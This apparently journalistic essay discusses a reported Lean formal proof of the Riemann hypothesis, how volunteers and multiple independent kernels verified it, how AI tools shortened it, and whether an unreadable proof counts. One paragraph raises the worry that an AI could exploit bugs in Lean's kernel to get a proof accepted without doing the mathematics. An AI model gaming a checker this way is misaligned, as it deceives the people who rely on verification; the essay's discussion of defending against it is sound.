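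Formal statements can go wrong in small ways. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge used a definition already in Mathlib, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the year before. It is the usual statement of the hypothesis, with s = 1 also excluded because the zeta function has no finite value there. The definition is short enough for people to check by eye. By contrast, Buzzard points out that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, currently needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

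Compiling the code makes Lean check every file and report any errors. Jay says this took a powerful machine about 21 hours. Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented his own run in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by the afternoon of the announcement, and dozens of other people got the same result.

Code that compiles may not prove what its title suggests. An author could redefine the zeta function somewhere in 17 million lines and then prove something trivial about the new function. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file that contains the theorem statements and imports only Mathlib. Two programs then compared it with Alpöge's theorems, including the definitions they depend on, and found that they matched.

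An author could also slip in an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Sutherland's list contains only Lean's three standard ones: roughly, that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from anything nonempty, and that one can treat equivalent objects as a single object. According to Maier, a text search also found no uses of "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

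All the checking ultimately depends on the kernel, Lean's small core. Some of Alpöge's code skips Lean's earlier checks, so the kernel is the only safeguard there. But the kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless asked to. Aaronson thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly do it, but saw no sign that it had happened here.

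The remedy is to export the proof in a plain format and run other checkers on it, since different programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Alpöge's exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. A checker called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and Breitner's checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. Con-leche comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, as long as the set theory behind that proof is consistent.

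De Moura, the creator of Lean, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein also ran their checks with Claude's help. The checking did not depend on Claude alone, because Lean's kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and other people had separately developed two successful checkers, nanoda and lean4lean. Sutherland told Scientific American, in a comment that Maier quotes, that the chance of something "fishy" in the proof was "approximately zero".

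Lean's kernel had accepted every compiled file on the first day, but Maier reports that its much slower check of the exported proof was still running on the morning of 22 November. By then Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic were using Claude to rewrite the proof. On 25 November they published two editions, one of about 300,000 lines of code, meant for reading, and another of about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein ran the full comparison on the shorter edition, using Lean's strictest settings. After five hours all six kernels had accepted it, and its theorems were identical to Alpöge's, so anyone concerned about the unfinished check could rely on this proof instead.

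### The generalized hypothesis and the limits of checking

The joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities certifies only the Riemann hypothesis and does not mention the generalized version. Sutherland and Rubinstein checked all five of Alpöge's main theorems, including the generalized version, which extends the hypothesis to every Dirichlet L-function. These functions are relatives of the zeta function whose terms have coefficients that repeat in a pattern. One example, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ⋯, helps describe how primes are distributed between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Mathematicians sometimes use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much larger families of functions, which the proof does not cover. Alpöge expects that, with more time, the method will extend to one of these broader versions, the extended Riemann hypothesis.

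The check establishes that the theorems it covers follow from Lean's axioms, regardless of how the proof was found or whether anyone has read it. It does not show which of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas contain the new ideas, or why those ideas work. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

A successful check also doesn't show that a description of the proof in ordinary language is accurate. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Alpöge avoided that problem by publishing no written proof, but the Lean check cannot confirm that his four-page sketch describes the code accurately.

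### Earlier than forecast

The proof appeared seven years and 11 months after Strogatz's essay, much sooner than forecasters had expected. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that they "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Mowshowitz traces the 2035 date to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the projected date had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many people there do not keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near as early as 2026.

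At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he answered that nobody could be sure of such things any more. Claude, by contrast, when asked for the chance that an effort like this would succeed within a 40-day window, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later concluded that its worst error was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

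## Can people understand the proof?

Strogatz gave the proof of the four-color theorem as an example of one that convinces people without enlightening them. Mathematicians have had half a century to improve on that proof, and their progress gives some idea of what to expect for the Riemann hypothesis.

### What happened to the four-color theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced their proof of the four-color theorem in 1976 and published it the next year. They supposed that some map needs five colors and considered the smallest such map. They showed by hand that it would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of well over a thousand. They then used a computer to check that, for every arrangement on the list, a four-coloring of some smaller map would extend to the whole map. The smallest map needing five colors therefore could not contain any of the arrangements,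 which contradicts the first step, so no such map exists.

Some people worried about errors in the program or in the long handwritten part. But nearly everyone in the field accepted the four color theorem, according to the online commenter nicf, who teaches mathematics to high-school students on weekends. They still wanted a pattern that explained why four colors are enough, which the proof didn't provide because it only ruled out a long list of possible exceptions.

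The commenter contrasts this with the theorem that five colors are enough, which has a beautiful proof. Every map has a country with at most five neighbors. Leave that country blank and color the rest with five colors. If the neighbors use only four of the colors, the fifth is free for the blank country. Otherwise the neighbors are, in order around it, red, blue, green, yellow and white. Start at the red neighbor and swap red and green throughout the chain of red and green countries connected to it. This frees red, unless the chain reaches the green neighbor. In that case the chain and the blank country form a ring that separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbor frees blue. Anyone who follows this can see that five colors are enough because the two chains cannot cross on a flat map.

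In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the list of arrangements for the four-color theorem to 633, which still had to be checked by computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, which settled any remaining doubts about correctness. Thomas Hales, whose computer-assisted proof about stacking spheres was also formally checked, says in Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* that he was finally "able to let go" of details he had carried in his head for years. But neither the shorter list nor the formal check showed mathematicians the pattern they had wanted to see.

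### Length, exposition and ability

A proof may be hard to understand because it is too long to read, because nobody has written a proper account of it, or because its ideas are beyond human ability. The four-color proof is hard mainly because of its length, since its strategy fits in a paragraph and the rest is repetitive. Strogatz's argument that human neurons are slow implies a proof whose ideas are beyond us. Readers could not understand such a proof even if it were short and well written.

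The Riemann proof looked too long to read. Alpöge said that his English draft had 250,000 pages, which would take about 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Three days after the announcement, he admitted that this figure was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The draft has about 60,000 pages, which would take about eight years to read at the same rate. Alpöge explained that he could not produce anything readable anyway, so he had aimed for length, and he bet that most of the draft was unnecessary.

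Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, similarly estimated that reading the original Lean code at ordinary speed would take more than 13 working years. At the same speed, Anthropic's 300,000-line edition would take about three months, and the 76,000-line edition just over three weeks. Understanding code takes longer than reading it, but a determined person could manage either edition.

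Rewriting the proof made it shorter. Jay reports that volunteers had tried deleting all the code the final theorems did not use, but this removed at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Jay also estimates that the 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That estimate uses the joke figure of 250,000 pages, and using 60,000 instead gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because compact code packs more mathematics into each line. Still, the Riemann proof lost more than 99% of its lines in less than a week, whereas the four-color proof took about 20 years to lose roughly half its cases.

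The lack of an exposition is a more serious obstacle. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts could not make sense of the outline in Alpöge's four-page note. One wrote that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and took the proof seriously only because of the Lean code.

Rubinstein had a 164-page guide ready the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The longer version works through the simplest case in full. Another guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the code. It also summarizes the argument, roughly as follows for the zeta function. The proof shows that a weighted sum over prime powers, minus its expected value, never rises much above √x in certain ranges of x, which start as far out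 as one likes. A zero to the right of the critical line would push this difference higher somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero. There can be no nontrivial zero to the left either, because the zeta function's symmetry pairs each nontrivial zero s with one at 1 − s.

Number theorists understand the second half of this argument well. The difficulty is in the limit on the sum, which appears to be the same inequality that Rubinstein's guide leaves unproved. Readers therefore know where the explanation is missing, which is much more than they knew on 20 November.

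There is much less evidence that the ideas are beyond human ability. Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, one of the main subjects involved, but he blames his own youthful stubbornness, and other number theorists specialize in it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how Thorne, a Cambridge number theorist, lectured on the proof on 1 December to hundreds of mathematicians, who crowded into the department's main lecture theatre. It is quite possible that specialists will together understand the whole argument without any one person ever knowing every part in detail, as is already the case in much of modern mathematics.

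In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel before the proof appeared, *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, described two forms it might take. It might connect existing fields. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery met the physicist Freeman Dyson by chance and showed him a formula about pairs of zeta zeros, which Dyson recognized from the study of random matrices, which physicists apply to the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A language model trained on both fields should be able to find such a similarity without a chance meeting. Or the proof might need a new theory. Mathematicians could not prove Fermat's Last Theorem until they had developed the theories of elliptic curves and modular forms and could ask how the two were connected.

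From what people know of the Riemann proof, it seems to rely more on connecting existing ideas than on entirely new concepts. It links Stepanov's method with theta lifts and draws heavily on established theories. Readers can learn those theories from books and colleagues, but nobody would have that help with entirely new concepts. This is only weak evidence against Strogatz's explanation, because the unexplained inequality could still contain something new. Two weeks is also a very short time to digest a proof of this size. The evidence for his view would be much stronger if specialists studied a short, complete account of the inequality for years and still could not see why it held.

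### Must people understand a proof for it to count?

About a year before the announcement, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg told 3Blue1Brown that he would not regard a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof. Cutts quotes him as saying, "I just don't care that that exists." On this view, the purpose of a proof is to produce understanding, which code that nobody can follow does not do.

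In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede defend a similar position in more detail. They argue that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because each reader can in principle check it alone. For readers to do this, the proof has to be intelligible, and people have to be able to share its ideas. Mathematicians commonly treat formal proof as the ideal that ordinary proofs approximate, but De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to adopt a different one.

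Their point about testimony seems to me…
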